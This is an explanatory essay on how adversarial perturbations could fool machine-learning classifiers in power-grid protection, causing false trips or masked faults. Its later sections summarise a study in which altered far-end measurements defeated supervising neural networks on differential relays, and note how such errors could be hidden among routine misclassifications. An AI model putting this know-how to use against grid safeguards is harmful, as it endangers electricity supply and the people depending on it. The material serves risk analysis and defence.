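# False trips and masked faults as consequences of fooled grid classifiers

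## How faults are cleared and where classifiers sit

A fault in an electric power grid is an abnormal connection, usually a short circuit, between two conductors or between a conductor and the earth. Lightning, fallen trees and worn insulation cause faults, and the resulting current can wreck equipment if nothing interrupts it. Grids therefore rely on protective relays, which detect faults from measured currents and voltages and signal a circuit breaker, a heavy automatic switch, to open and cut off the damaged part. Relays have traditionally followed fixed rules, such as a limit on the current. Researchers now propose machine-learning classifiers for some of the same work. A fault classifier uses currents and voltages to determine whether there is a fault, and often its type or location. An event classifier identifies wider disturbances, such as the loss of a large generator.

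A grid classifier makes mistakes, and someone who can alter its input measurements can cause them deliberately. It may report a fault that does not exist, which can lead to a false trip, the disconnection of equipment that had no fault. It may also produce a masked fault, a real fault that it fails to report or prevents from being cleared. The harm depends on what receives the classifier's output, and writers disagree about which error is the greater danger. Some hold that a fooled classifier changes little because other equipment backs it up. Others see the main danger in false trips, in faults that stay uncleared, or in disturbances that stay hidden from grid operators. These positions come from separate literatures, and writers in one seldom respond to those in another.

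### One short circuit, from start to finish

*Dependability of Transient-Based Line Protection Elements and Schemes* (Kasztenny, 2023) describes a fault on a 40-mile, 345-kilovolt transmission line in a 60-hertz grid. A short circuit formed between one of the line's three conductors and the ground. The voltage at that spot collapsed, sending waves of current and voltage towards both ends of the line. There, instrument transformers scaled the currents and voltages down to signals small enough for a relay to sample. The relays at the two ends exchanged measurements over optical fibre, which added a delay of 0.35 milliseconds, and issued their trip orders 0.8 milliseconds after the fault began. The same relays also used a second method, in which each end permits the other to trip once it detects the fault in the direction of the protected line. This method reached the same result at about 2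 milliseconds.

A trip order energises a coil that releases the breaker's mechanism. The contacts part, but an arc keeps conducting between them until the alternating current passes through zero and the arc goes out. The breakers needed about 23 milliseconds for this, so the whole fault lasted 24 milliseconds, or one and a half cycles. These relays are unusually fast, and Kasztenny works for the company that makes them. Distance relays, which estimate how far away a fault is from the ratio of voltage to current, are more common. *Cybersecurity for Distance Relay Protection* (McDermott, Doty and colleagues, 2020) puts the total time for faults they clear without deliberate delay at around 5 cycles, or 83 milliseconds.

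Some faults are much easier to recognize than others. *Protection-Oriented Assessment of Machine Learning-Based Fault Detection in Power Systems* (Oelhaf, Kordowich and colleagues, 2026) uses 9,022 simulated faults on a 90-kilovolt double line. Among the faults that lasted long enough to measure, the largest current in the first full cycle ranged from 283 to 27,395 amperes. A current near the top of that range is clearly a fault, but one near the bottom could be ordinary load on a busy line.

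The relay is only one part of the protection system. The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC) sets reliability standards for the continent's large grids, and its *Reliability Fundamentals of System Protection* (2010) also includes the sensing inputs, the communication channels, the substation's direct-current supply and the wiring to the breaker's trip coil. A failure in any of these parts can keep the breaker from tripping.

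Backup protection, which is slower by design, then has to clear the fault. If the relay has ordered a trip and current still flows, a breaker-failure scheme opens the surrounding breakers. If the relay never orders a trip, relays at neighbouring substations must detect the fault from further away. They wait so that the nearer relay can act first, and McDermott and colleagues put the resulting fault duration at around 25 cycles, or 60 to 90 for the most distant coverage. NERC's *Protection System Reliability* (2009) works through a case in which the relay at one end of a line has failed. In that case, the grid inevitably loses a generator along with the line. It is harder for the remote relays to respond the further away they are, and they may operate one after another or not at all.

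A protection failure is generally called a misoperation. NERC's *Protection System Misoperation Identification and Correction*, a binding standard for grid owners, lists six kinds: a failure to trip, a slow trip and an unnecessary trip, each either during a fault or under other conditions. The standard treats everything that protects one piece of equipment as a single system, so a relay's failure to operate during a fault is not a misoperation if another relay on the same line clears the fault properly. Much of the disagreement over fooled classifiers is about whether another relay would do so.

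### Dependability and security

Engineers divide the reliability of protection into dependability and security. Dependability is the ability to operate when there is a fault to clear. Security is the ability not to operate when the grid is healthy or the fault is on a line that other protection covers. It does not refer to defence against attackers, which is called cybersecurity. Either kind of failure takes extra equipment out of service, and a dependability failure also makes the fault last longer. NERC notes in its 2009 paper that a security failure typically does not delay the clearing of a real fault.

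The two conflict because some faults resemble some harmless conditions. A tree that touches a line through a high resistance draws little current, while a large transformer draws a lot when an operator switches it on. A relay sensitive enough to detect the tree will sometimes trip for the transformer. Distance creates the same conflict. *Dependability Versus Security* (Pond, Lu and Mack, 2009) describes how engineers traditionally set certain relay elements to cover 120 to 150 percent of the line, to make sure they detect a solid short circuit at the far end. The extra reach covers part of the next line, and the relay should not trip for faults there, so these elements trip only after receiving a permissive signal from the other end.

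Utilities move back and forth between the two aims. According to Pond and colleagues, a utility typically makes its relays more sensitive after a failure to trip. Several years may pass before a healthy line trips. Engineers then tend to undo the change, which starts the cycle again.

Adding relays does not remove the trade-off between missed faults and needless trips. If either of two relays can trip the breaker, the pair will miss fewer faults but cause more needless trips. If both must agree, the effect reverses. Protection engineers have traditionally favoured dependability over security because a well-connected grid can usually spare a line. But Kasztenny calls security "paramount" for his fast relays. Their logic checks several assumptions before permitting a trip, which sacrifices some dependability.

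A machine-learning detector brings the same choice in the form of a threshold. The model gives out a probability that there is a fault, and an engineer has to choose how high that probability must be to count as a trip. Oelhaf and colleagues fixed a ceiling α on the false-trip rate (FTR), the share of fault-free windows of measurement that the model flags. Under that ceiling they chose the threshold τ with the lowest missed-trip rate (MTR), the share of windows from a developed fault that the model passes over:

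minimise MTR(τ), subject to FTR(τ) ≤ α

The best model was a gradient-boosted tree, which adds up the outputs of many small decision trees. It missed 0.007 percent of the fault windows with α at one in a thousand, and 1.6 percent with α at one in a hundred thousand. With the same change in α, the miss rate of logistic regression, a simple linear model, rose from 2 percent to 46 percent. A strict ceiling is hard to avoid because the detectors decided every 2.5 milliseconds in testing. At that rate, a detector makes some 35 million decisions a day, nearly all of them with no fault present.

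All three learned models in the study scored above 0.999 on AUC-ROC, the usual summary measure of how well a classifier separates two classes across all thresholds, but their missed-trip rates at the same ceiling differed by a factor of roughly 280. The trade-off may be less favourable in practice than in simulation, because the simulated measurements were ideal and the data contained no transformer energisation or routine switching, which test a relay's security.

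### Synchrophasors, alarm displays and remedial action schemes

Most relays work from measurements at the equipment they protect. Wider events require simultaneous measurements from many places, which synchrophasors supply. A phasor describes an alternating voltage by its magnitude and angle. A phasor measurement unit (PMU) computes these against a satellite-synchronised clock, typically 30 or 60 times a second in a 60-hertz grid, and timestamps each value so that angles from sites hundreds of miles apart can be compared. The power P that flows between two points depends on the difference θ between their voltage angles, roughly as P = (V₁V₂/X) sin θ, where V₁ and V₂ are the voltages and X is the reactance of the line between them. When generators in one region swing against those in another, θ rises and falls, often over one to several seconds. Synchrophasors show this clearly, whereas older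 telemetry, which updates every few seconds, blurs it. Event classifiers mostly detect patterns of this kind. *A Scoping Review of Machine Learning Applications in Power System Protection* (Oelhaf, Kordowich and colleagues, 2025) uses "disturbance" for abnormal states that do not necessarily require immediate disconnection, and notes that their signatures are weaker and more spread out than those of faults.

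Operators in a control room learn of such events largely from an alarm display. Software collects breaker positions, line flows and voltages, compares them with limits, and lists whatever has changed or gone out of range. A bad storm can add dozens of entries in seconds, many of them consequences of others. An event classifier could reduce them to a single message, such as "generator tripped in the north". The display does not open breakers itself, so the operator decides how to respond, and may telephone a power station, shift generation between plants, switch a line or, as a last resort, disconnect customers.

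A remedial action scheme (RAS) automatically sheds generation or load, or switches lines, when it detects a predefined condition. Suppose two heavily loaded lines carry the output of a remote power station and one of them trips. The other may overload, or the station's generators may fall out of step with the rest of the grid, so the scheme immediately disconnects some of the generators. It acts to protect the whole system after relays have isolated whatever failed. These schemes have their own design rules and are outside the scope of NERC's misoperation standard.

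### Adversarial perturbations

An adversarial perturbation is a small, deliberate change to a model's input that changes its output. If x is the set of measurements that reach the model and f(x) is the label it returns, the attacker looks for a change δ, no larger than a bound ε, such that f(x + δ) differs from f(x). The effect became well known in image recognition, where a change too faint for a person to notice can change the label. In a grid, the input is a window of currents, voltages or synchrophasors, and a "small" change might be one that stays within the normal error of the instruments.

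An attacker picks the change to which the model is most sensitive, so random noise of the same size usually has far less effect. A model can therefore score almost perfectly on ordinary test data and still be fooled by an attack. Oelhaf and colleagues report how far each of their own detectors' outputs lies from the threshold, but note that this measures "threshold proximity, not perturbation robustness".

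What an attacker can achieve depends partly on how much they know about the model, how many measurements they can alter, and when they can alter them. Full access to the model's internal parameters (a white-box attack) is the most favorable assumption for the attacker. In a black-box attack, the attacker can only submit inputs and observe outputs, or must build a substitute model and hope that a perturbation that fools it also fools the original. Physical laws also limit the attacker. The currents that meet at a junction must add up to zero, and other software that checks the data may flag a change that breaks this rule.

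Research on such attacks is largely separate from research on protection. The scoping review by Oelhaf and colleagues covers 119 studies of machine learning in protection and disturbance management. It excludes work on false data injection, the general term for feeding altered measurements into grid software, as outside the scope of physical protection.

### Five places for a classifier

The table lists five places where a classifier could sit, with times given as orders of magnitude. Classifiers that can open a breaker are still mostly proposals. Oelhaf, Kordowich and colleagues (2026) point out in *A Standardized Framework for Machine Learning in Power System Protection* that there is no established basis for testing, auditing or certifying machine-learning methods used in protection.

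| Place of the classifier | False report | Missed event | Wrong event type | How quickly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Makes the trip decision | The breaker opens on healthy equipment: a false trip | The fault continues until another relay or backup protection clears it | The wrong conductor may open, or the breaker may reclose onto a lasting fault | Milliseconds to decide, tens of milliseconds to open the breaker |
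| Supervises a relay's trip (a supervising model) | Nothing by itself; a needless trip order from the relay now goes through | The model blocks a correct trip: a masked fault until something else clears it | Serious if the label is a harmless condition, otherwise often without effect | Milliseconds to block; the harm grows for as long as the fault lasts |
| Feeds a remedial action scheme | The scheme sheds generation or load without cause | The scheme stays idle, and an overload or instability may spread | The scheme carries out the remedy for a different event | A fraction of a second to a few seconds |
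| Informs an operator | Wasted attention, perhaps a needless switching order | The operator finds out late, or from other alarms | The operator looks in the wrong place or picks the wrong remedy | Minutes |
| Analyses events afterwards | Engineers investigate something that did not happen | A defect stays in service | Engineers correct the wrong thing | Days to months |

When a classifier outputs "no fault" while a live conductor lies on the ground, the consequence depends on the classifier's role. If only the classifier can trip the breaker, the fault continues until backup protection clears it. If a conventional relay works in parallel and either can trip the breaker, the relay clears the fault. If the classifier supervises the relay, its wrong output blocks a correct trip. If the classifier only informs operators, the relays still open the breaker, and other alarms may supply the missing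 information.

A model that reports a fault on a healthy line will disconnect it if the model acts alone or if either the model or a relay can trip the line. If the model supervises the relay, the line stays connected unless the relay errs at the same moment. Supervision makes a missed fault more harmful, however, because the model then blocks a correct trip that the relay could otherwise have made by itself.

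A little probability shows how complete the exchange is. Suppose the relay misses a share m of faults and gives a false trip in a share f of fault-free cases, the model has the corresponding shares m′ and f′, and their errors are independent:

| Arrangement | Faults missed | False trips |
|---|---|---|
| Either can trip | m × m′ | about f + f′ |
| Both must agree | about m + m′ | f × f′ |

An attacker with full control of the model's output can raise its miss rate m′ or its false-trip rate f′ to 1 at a chosen moment. If either the relay or the model can trip the breaker alone, a model that misses every fault leaves the combined miss rate at the relay's own rate m, the same as without the model, but a model that falsely reports a fault makes a false trip certain. If both must agree, a false report leaves the combined false-trip rate at the relay's own rate f, but a "no fault" output masks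 every fault that the pair should clear. These extremes assume that the relay receives sound data. If it shares its inputs with the model, one alteration may affect both, although a perturbation tuned to a learned model may not affect a relay that follows fixed rules.

No person can intervene within a few milliseconds, so only other equipment can catch an error in the trip decision. An operator reading a classifier's output on a screen has minutes to compare it with breaker positions and meter readings. A remedial action scheme acts too fast for that check, and one of its decisions may disconnect several generators or a whole district.

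The effect of a brief error also depends on where the classifier sits. In the tests by Oelhaf and colleagues, between 11 and 19 percent of the simulated episodes, depending on the detector, contained at least one false indication after the fault had cleared. The study counts any positive indication as a "trip", although no breaker was connected. A false indication lasting one window would only flicker on a display, but if it controlled a breaker directly, it could disconnect a line just as the grid was recovering. An engineer can filter out brief errors by requiring several positive windows in a row before the breaker opens, but this slows the trip.

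A wrong event type does harm only where the response depends on the label. Many relays open all three conductors of a line for any fault, so mistaking one conductor for another does not change the response. On some lines, relays open only the faulted conductor so that the other two can keep carrying power. There, the same mistake would open a healthy conductor and leave the faulted one connected. In a remedial action scheme, each label can trigger a different remedy.

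The effect of a false trip also depends on the condition of the grid. Planners build large grids to withstand the loss of any single line, so one false trip on a mild night may not cut off anyone's supply. When demand is high and a neighbouring line is out for repair, the same trip can overload the remaining lines. In a 2011 letter quoted in NERC's misoperation standard, Gerry Cauley, then the organisation's president, wrote that misoperations of relays or automatic controls helped spread nearly all major system failures, except perhaps those caused by severe weather. Chance errors occur regardless of the grid's condition, but an attacker can wait until the grid is already strained.

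Even in the slowest place in the table, the review of past breaker operations, a classifier's error can lead to a missed fault. NERC's standard gives owners 120 days after a breaker operates to determine whether their protection misoperated, and 60 days from finding a cause to plan a correction or explain why none is possible or worthwhile. Regional bodies then review the results. ReliabilityFirst's *2025 RF Misoperation Assessment* (2025) describes peer reviews of each quarter's data and a yearly search for root causes. The same records are the basis for industry-wide findings, such as the conclusion of Oak Ridge National Laboratory's *NERC MISOPS* that unnecessary trips are by far the largest category of reported misoperations. If a classifier that sorts these records labels a correct trip as unnecessary, no breaker moves, but engineers who trust the label may make the relay less sensitive,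 as utilities tend to do after an unnecessary trip. Some months later, the relay may fail to detect a real fault on that line.

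## The case that a fooled classifier changes little

Someone who doubts that fooled classifiers matter can accept that attackers are able to fool them. The doubt concerns how much the deception adds. Take an attacker with a given kind of access to a grid, and let H stand for the worst harm that this access makes possible. The classifier's contribution is then:

added harm = H(grid with the classifier) − H(same grid without it)

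This difference could be close to zero for any of three reasons. The classifier may control nothing, its everyday errors may be so frequent that no engineer would let it control anything, or the access needed to fool it may already let the attacker do the damage more directly. The evidence for these claims is scattered, and most of it comes from work on other questions, such as how to test a model or what a grid operator might use one for.

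### Where grid operators use machine learning today

Research on fault classifiers has mostly been done in simulation. A scoping review by Oelhaf and colleagues covered 119 peer-reviewed studies from 2020 to 2024, and only 16 percent, or about 19, used any real-world data. Such data can be recordings of past faults, with no model connected to live equipment. Few studies used hardware-in-the-loop tests, in which a physical device exchanges signals with a simulated grid.

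The studies also leave out much of what an engineer needs to know before installing a model. Few report how long the model takes to run or how much memory it needs, so it is often unclear whether it could run on a relay. Nearly a quarter give no performance measure beyond a general statement of accuracy, which can make a useless detector look excellent. If one measurement window in a thousand contains a fault, a model that always outputs "no fault" is right 99.9 percent of the time.

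A review of research papers can miss products that manufacturers sell and trials that utilities never publish, but grid operators' own accounts fill part of this gap. The Electric Reliability Council of Texas (ERCOT) manages about 90 percent of the state's electric load. Its *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* (2025) describes two forecasting tools in service. One predicts how much energy the grid's batteries hold, and the other predicts the demand of large customers that can vary their consumption. ERCOT was also developing a tool to find anomalies in market prices, and had traced most of these anomalies to faulty input data. None of the three tools is involved in opening breakers.

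Oscillation detection appears only in ERCOT's table of potential applications, which ERCOT calls preliminary. ERCOT suggests that a model could learn how oscillations travel through the network and use this to find where they start. The table also includes a model for detecting telemetry that does not fit the equipment it comes from. Relays are not in the table, but this is weak evidence about them because ERCOT does not own the lines and power stations that relays protect.

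Other operators are similarly cautious. PJM Interconnection, which runs the grid in a large part of the eastern United States, expects that AI's potential "will not be fully realized overnight" (*Insights from PJM Interconnection's Exploration of Artificial Intelligence*, 2024). ISON's *Knowledge Sharing Brief AI in Power Systems* (2024), written for system operators, describes current research as work on automated decision support for operations and planning. The international engineering association CIGRE ran a working group on machine learning in grid operation from 2022 to 2024, which it hoped would ease problems such as data overload and the mental load on operators. NERC said in a November 2024 white paper that the human operator should have the final input.

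A fooled forecasting tool could still do harm. If it overestimates the energy stored in batteries, operators may hold too little generation in reserve. But that would be a different kind of error from a false trip or a masked fault, and operators would have hours to correct it using other information.

Protection also requires a qualification step that forecasting does not. Before a conventional relay enters service, testers check it against common requirements such as the international standard IEC 60255, and an independent body assesses the results. No comparable process exists for learned models. Oelhaf and colleagues, in their framework paper of August 2026, propose what a study should specify before anyone interprets its scores, including which measurements the model receives and how soon it must decide. They call the framework "not yet a deployment certificate". Qualification would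 also require tests on field recordings, on communication failures and on harmless events that resemble faults, such as a large motor starting.

A utility that wanted to let a learned model control a breaker would have no recognised test to rely on. This is good evidence that such control is rare, but it does not prove that it never happens, since nobody appears to have counted the models in service.

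### Everyday errors

A model can be unfit to trip a breaker even when nobody attacks it. *Characterizing Cross-Relay Generalization Failure in Machine Learning-Based Power System Protection* (Nadayil Kizhakkethil, Oelhaf and colleagues, 2026) examines what happens when a detector trained on one relay's measurements receives those of another. The study used 4,667 simulated fault events on a 110-kilovolt network. The network has three buses (junctions where lines meet) in a row, with two parallel lines between each neighboring pair. Each line has a relay at both ends, for a total of eight.

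For each relay, the team trained a multilayer perceptron, a simple kind of neural network, on the three currents and three voltages measured there. Every 5 milliseconds, the network used the latest 50 milliseconds of measurements to classify whether there was a fault anywhere in the grid. The team tested each of the eight models at all eight relays, 64 combinations in all, and repeated the whole experiment with five random seeds. The tests used 701 simulations that were not used in training.

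The team chose each model's threshold t at its home relay by maximising Youden's J, the difference between the share of fault windows that the model catches (the true-positive rate, TPR) and the share of healthy windows that it wrongly flags (the false-positive rate, FPR):

J(t) = TPR(t) − FPR(t)

They then kept the same threshold at every other relay. The results, averaged over the five seeds, were as follows:

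| Where the team tested the model | Healthy windows flagged as faults | Fault windows missed |
|---|---|---|
| The relay it was trained on | 8.8% | 39.9% |
| The seven other relays, on average | 34.1% | 31.8% |
| Another relay at the same bus | 9.6% | 38.5% |
| From one outer bus to the other | 13.2% | 40.5% |
| From the middle bus to an outer bus | 67.0% | 16.6% |
| From an outer bus to the middle bus | 36.0% | 36.1% |

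Moving a model to a different relay roughly quadrupled its false alarms and somewhat reduced its misses. The effect depended heavily on location. Models from the middle bus flagged two thirds of the healthy windows at the outer buses, while models moved between relays at the same bus performed almost as they did at their original relays. In the worst combination for each seed, the false-alarm rate averaged 91 percent.

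A common summary score conceals all of this. The F1-score combines true positives (TP), false positives (FP) and false negatives (FN):

F1 = 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN)

F1 barely changed, from 0.730 at home to 0.734 elsewhere, because the extra false alarms and the avoided misses offset each other in the denominator while the number of true positives rose. An engineer who looked only at this score would conclude that the models transferred without loss. Nadayil Kizhakkethil and colleagues also tried to relate the errors to differences in how a network internally represented data from two relays. They found no consistent relationship, so this measure would not help a utility predict which relays would be affected.

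These error rates are far too high for a trip decision. A model that decides every 5 milliseconds makes 200 decisions a second. If healthy operation resembled the fault-free windows in the study, a false-alarm rate of 8.8 percent would produce about 18 false indications a second at the home relay, and a rate of 34.1 percent would produce about 68 elsewhere. No utility would connect such a detector directly to a breaker, so an attacker would have no such connection to exploit.

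But the study used a deliberately plain model as a baseline, and Nadayil Kizhakkethil and colleagues warn against generalising the size of the effect. The network received raw, unscaled measurements. Youden's J also gives false alarms and misses equal weight per percentage point, whereas a protection engineer would demand a much lower false-alarm rate and might adjust the threshold at each new relay. The threshold explains only part of the loss, because the AUC, which does not depend on any one threshold, also fell, from 0.793 to 0.749.

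The task was also unusual. A line relay normally has to trip for faults on its own line, but these models had to detect a fault anywhere in the network from measurements at a single point, which a distant fault may hardly affect. Windows were also labeled faulty even when they overlapped the fault only very slightly, which makes some misses almost unavoidable. On a different test, the detectors in the previous section missed few fault windows even under a strict ceiling on false trips, so learned models can do much better.

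Poor measurements can also cause errors. In the framework paper, Oelhaf and colleagues tested how well two models identified the type of simulated faults and located them along the line, with and without noise, timing errors and the distortion that occurs when a large current saturates a current transformer. Under the worst conditions, a gradient-boosted tree's macro-F1 for fault type, an F1-score averaged equally over all types, fell from 0.745 to 0.274, while a multilayer perceptron's fell only from 0.991 to 0.959. The perceptron lost more accuracy at locating faults. Its average error grew from about 10 to 24 percent of the line's length, while the tree's grew from 15 to 21 percent. The model with the best score on clean data may therefore be the wrong choice for a substation with imperfect instruments.

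Utilities also have little reason to replace the conventional method for some tasks, such as locating a fault. Engineers can calculate a fault's position from voltages and currents measured at both ends of the line. With 20 milliseconds of clean data, this calculation had an average error of 5.4 percent of the line's length, against 10.2 percent for the best of the classical learned models. The conventional method had an advantage in this comparison because it was given the line's true electrical properties and the correct conductors to analyse, though a utility usually knows the properties of its own lines.

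All of this is a strong argument about bad models, because ordinary testing would expose them, but it is less reassuring about good ones. In the same framework paper, the perceptron wrongly assigned a fault type to only 3 of 117,286 pre-fault windows. At 200 windows a second, that would be about one false indication every three minutes, before an engineer filtered out brief errors. Oelhaf and colleagues caution that their figure is not a false-trip rate, since they modelled no trip logic and had no harmless disturbances in the data.

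A model that passed such broader tests could be put in the trip path and still be vulnerable to an adversarial perturbation. Everyday errors therefore delay the danger, because they keep weak models from being given control of breakers.

### Easier routes for an attacker

Even if a utility connected a classifier to a breaker, the classifier would add nothing to the harm that two kinds of attacker could do. An attacker who could send commands to the breaker could open it directly, and so would gain nothing by fooling the model. An attacker who could freely rewrite every measurement that reaches a conventional relay could make a healthy line look faulty, and the relay would trip as its rules require.

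Oelhaf and colleagues make a similar point in their scoping review. They consider data poisoning (corrupting the examples a model learns from) and tampering with the model itself less relevant in secured environments, where they write that direct manipulation of sensor data is "often more effective". They offer no experiment or incident in support. Even if they are right, the remark does not settle the matter, because an adversarial perturbation is itself a manipulation of sensor data. An attacker who prefers to alter measurements may still want to use them to fool a classifier, and Oelhaf and colleagues themselves ask researchers to prioritize adversarial robustness.

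The argument works best at the extremes. An attacker with no access can do nothing, and one with complete access has no need to fool a classifier. In between, the attacker can alter only some of the measurements, or can alter them only slightly without other checks detecting the change. If a relay trips when current exceeds 1,000 amperes and the line carries 400, an attacker who can shift the reading by 1 percent can raise it only to 404. Causing a trip would take a reading more than two and a half times the true value. A learned model responds to a pattern across hundreds or thousands of numbers (2,880 in the cross-relay study) instead of a single limit, so small changes spread over many of them may push its output over the threshold. Whether they do in practice has to be tested by experiment.

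A centralised classifier can also extend an attacker's reach. Unlike most relays, it combines measurements from many substations, so someone who controls the data from one may be able to influence a decision about a line elsewhere. About a quarter of the studies in the scoping review by Oelhaf and colleagues assume communication links exist, but few assess how reliable those links are.

The argument that attackers have easier routes than fooling a classifier is more convincing for false trips than for masked faults. A command to open a breaker has the same effect as a false trip, but it cannot mask a fault, because opening the breaker clears the fault. To keep a faulted line connected, an attacker has to stop the protection from working. An attacker who can change a relay's settings may be able to do that directly, but one who can only alter measurements would have to hide a real short circuit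 from the relay as it happened, and probably from the backup relays too. If a model can block a trip, the attacker may need only to change that model's output.

An attacker may also prefer the harder route of fooling the classifier because it can be easier to conceal. If someone opens a breaker by remote command, the control system's records may show the command, and investigators can ask who sent it. A misclassification involves no such command. If the model already makes frequent mistakes, engineers may assume a deliberately caused error is another of these and retrain the model or adjust its threshold while the attacker keeps the same access. Everyday errors are a reason not to connect a model to a breaker, but if a utility connected one anyway, those errors would also help conceal an attack.

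The strength of this argument depends on what access attackers obtain. Sending commands is the obvious choice for an attacker who has taken over a control room's systems, but one who has compromised only a single stream of measurements might have no way to affect a breaker except by fooling a classifier.

### How the position could change

The claim that a fooled classifier changes little mainly describes present practice, some of which is likely to change. Advisory tools, for example, may gain authority. ERCOT foresees that large language models could examine synchrophasor and other grid measurements and recommend emergency actions to operators, such as load shedding, the deliberate disconnection of customers. It also lists reasons for caution, including the models' poor handling of physical principles, their lack of safety guardrails and the cybersecurity risks, and it wants experts to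 oversee them.

NERC's principle that the operator should have the final input applies here, but its value depends on whether the operator has the time and independent information to disagree. If a model recommends disconnecting a district within the next minute, an operator who cannot check the reason may accept the advice, and operators already depend on software to know what has happened. A false recommendation would then have nearly the same effect as a false command, even though the model is formally advisory.

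ERCOT points out that measurements nobody previously considered sensitive may need stronger protection and more redundancy once a model uses them for critical decisions, which adds to the cost. Until that protection is in place, an attacker might find it easier to alter this data than to reach a breaker's controls. The easier-route argument would then count against the classifier, because using it would have created the easier route.

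ERCOT attributes the slow adoption of machine learning partly to the difficulty of explaining what a model has done. It hopes that explainable AI, a set of techniques for showing which inputs influenced an output, will increase trust. These techniques might help an operator notice that a recommendation rests on one suspicious measurement. They might also make a wrong answer more persuasive, because an explanation based on false data can still be coherent.

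Engineers have already put learned models into relays, at least as prototypes. The framework paper by Oelhaf and colleagues cites 2021 work by Jones, Summers and Reno, who embedded support-vector machines in relays for local distribution networks. A support-vector machine separates classes with a boundary placed as far as possible from the nearest examples. The models classified faults, estimated the region each fault was in and supported switching decisions. The work showed that the idea was feasible on a simulated feeder, the line that supplies customers in such a network, so no one's supply was at risk.

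Computing speed is unlikely to be the main obstacle. In the framework paper's tests, the perceptron classified a window in about 7 microseconds, while a new window arrived every 5,000 microseconds. The measurement left out the time needed to collect and transmit data, and a relay's processor may be slower than the study's computer, but the margin is large. The need for new methods is also growing. Solar plants, batteries and many wind turbines connect to the grid through inverters, electronic converters whose fault currents differ from those of conventional generators. Fixed-rule relays therefore have more difficulty recognising some faults, which is one of the main reasons researchers give for turning to machine learning.

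If a certification process for learned protection emerges, its effect on attacks will depend on what it tests. Oelhaf and colleagues suggest that utilities and manufacturers fix the task and the timing before they develop a model, agree on test conditions and acceptance criteria, and keep a versioned record of the results. The disturbances in their experiments (random noise, saturation and timing errors) are all accidental. A certificate based only on such conditions would remove one of the main obstacles to deployment, but the model's resistance to deliberate perturbations would remain unknown.

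The most direct objection to the idea that attackers can ignore classifiers comes from supervising models, which engineers may install precisely because they worry about forged measurements. The framework paper mentions work in which a physics-based method quickly detects a problem and a transformer, the type of neural network behind large language models, then distinguishes a physical fault from an attack on the measurements. If a relay can trip only when such a model classifies the fault as real, an attacker who wants a false trip has to fool the relay and the model at the same time. Experiments on supervising models test whether that is possible.

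A sceptic can answer that defeating this safeguard only returns the grid to its earlier condition, because the forged measurements would have tripped the line without the model anyway. A supervising model therefore cannot add to the harm from false trips as long as the relay behind it keeps the same settings. The answer no longer holds if engineers make the relay more sensitive because they trust the model to block mistakes. An attacker who fools the model would then face a relay that trips more readily than the old one did.

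The answer also does not cover masked faults, because a supervising model can block a correct trip. An attacker who could alter the same measurements might have achieved nothing before the utility installed the model.

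## The case that false trips are the main danger

Because a false trip needs no real fault, an attacker who can cause one can choose the line and the moment, whereas an attacker who wants to mask a fault has to wait for one or create it. People who regard false trips as the main danger add that needless disconnections can turn an ordinary disturbance into a wide outage. Laboratory studies support the claim that altered data can open a breaker, and the operating records of large grids support the claim that an open breaker can lead to a wide outage.

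### A relay that compares the two ends of a line

Saber, Maheshwari and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning-Based False Data Injection Detection in Differential Relays*, attacked a model that supervises a line current differential relay, which compares the current at the two ends of a line. On a healthy line, the current that enters at one end leaves at the other. A short circuit diverts some of it, so the currents at the two ends no longer match.

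Let i₁ be the current at the relay's own end and i₂ the current at the far end, each counted as positive when it flows into the line. The relay calculates two quantities:

differential current = |i₁ + i₂|

restraining current = |i₁| + |i₂|

It calls for a trip when the differential current reaches a threshold that rises with the restraining current. The threshold rises because instrument errors grow with the current. In the study, the threshold was 50 amperes, plus 20 percent of the restraining current up to 585 amperes, plus 40 percent of anything above that.

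Suppose 400 amperes flow through a healthy line. The differential current is zero, the restraining current is 800 amperes and the threshold is 253 amperes. If one instrument reads 5 percent too high, the differential current rises to only 20 amperes and the relay does nothing. Now suppose a short circuit draws 600 amperes from one end and 300 from the other. The differential current is 900 amperes, the threshold is 293, and the relay sends a trip signal.

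Differential relays detect even high-resistance faults, and they are less affected than other relays by small generators scattered around a network. This makes them attractive for microgrids, which are small networks that can supply themselves. But each relay depends on measurements sent over a communication link from the far end of the line, and someone who controls that link can make a healthy line look faulty. The measurements from the relay's own end are much harder to alter because they travel a short distance over copper wire.

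The supervising model is meant to catch such forgeries. It does nothing until the relay calls for a trip. It then examines about 67 milliseconds of current measurements from both ends, beginning two cycles before the event, and classifies them as a fault or an attack. The breaker opens only if both conditions hold:

trip = (the relay calls for a trip) and (the model outputs "fault")

Fooling the model alone therefore cannot trip the breaker, because the relay does not use the model when the measured currents match. Forged measurements that meet the relay's tripping rule also fail if the model classifies them as an attack. The attacker needs one set of altered measurements that both meets the rule and fools the model. A change that makes the data look more like a fault to the model might also bring the differential current back below the relay's threshold, so Saber and colleagues counted an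 attack as successful only if the model output "fault" and the measurements still met the relay's tripping rule.

### How often the attack succeeded

Saber and colleagues assume a powerful attacker, which they describe as the worst case. The attacker can read and change everything on the communication link and understands the relay's trip rule. The attacker also has the supervising model or enough information to copy it, perhaps through stolen credentials or an insider at the utility or the supplier. The attacker cannot alter the local measurements, create a physical fault or switch the line off directly. Saber and colleagues call the attack black-box at one point, but their method calculates its changes from the parameters of the model under attack, so an outsider would first need a close copy.

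The team simulated 25,560 faults on one line and 23,040 ordinary forgeries, made without regard to any supervising model, and held back a fifth of the cases for testing. It trained four kinds of neural network to tell the two apart: a multilayer perceptron, a convolutional network, which looks for local patterns, a long short-term memory network (LSTM), which processes a sequence in order, and a residual network, a deep network with shortcuts between its layers. All four did well against the ordinary forgeries. The team then added adversarial perturbations to the forgeries, changing only the measurements from the far end:

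| Supervising model | Forgeries successfully turned into false trips |
|---|---|
| Multilayer perceptron | 97.24% |
| LSTM | 49.77% |
| Convolutional network | 35.26% |
| Residual network | 9.78% |

The paper also gives a success rate of 99.74 percent for the perceptron. The gap may consist of forgeries that the perceptron missed even without perturbation, since its baseline accuracy was the lowest of the four models. Either way, the choice of model made a tenfold difference. Earlier research had proposed the perceptron for this job.

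An attacker with a copy of the model can test forgeries in private and send only one that works, so the attacker's chance of success can be higher than the 9.78 percent success rate. Matching the forgery to the current on the line at that moment would be harder. The experiments altered stored samples, while a real attacker would have to alter measurements as they arrived.

The changes described as "small" could be large. In the main tests, one step of the method could shift a reading by up to half of the largest value in the window, although no reading could leave the window's original range. With a limit of 30 percent, the perceptron still failed 93.66 percent of the time. The simulated relay had no separate filter for implausible data, which might have rejected changes this large.

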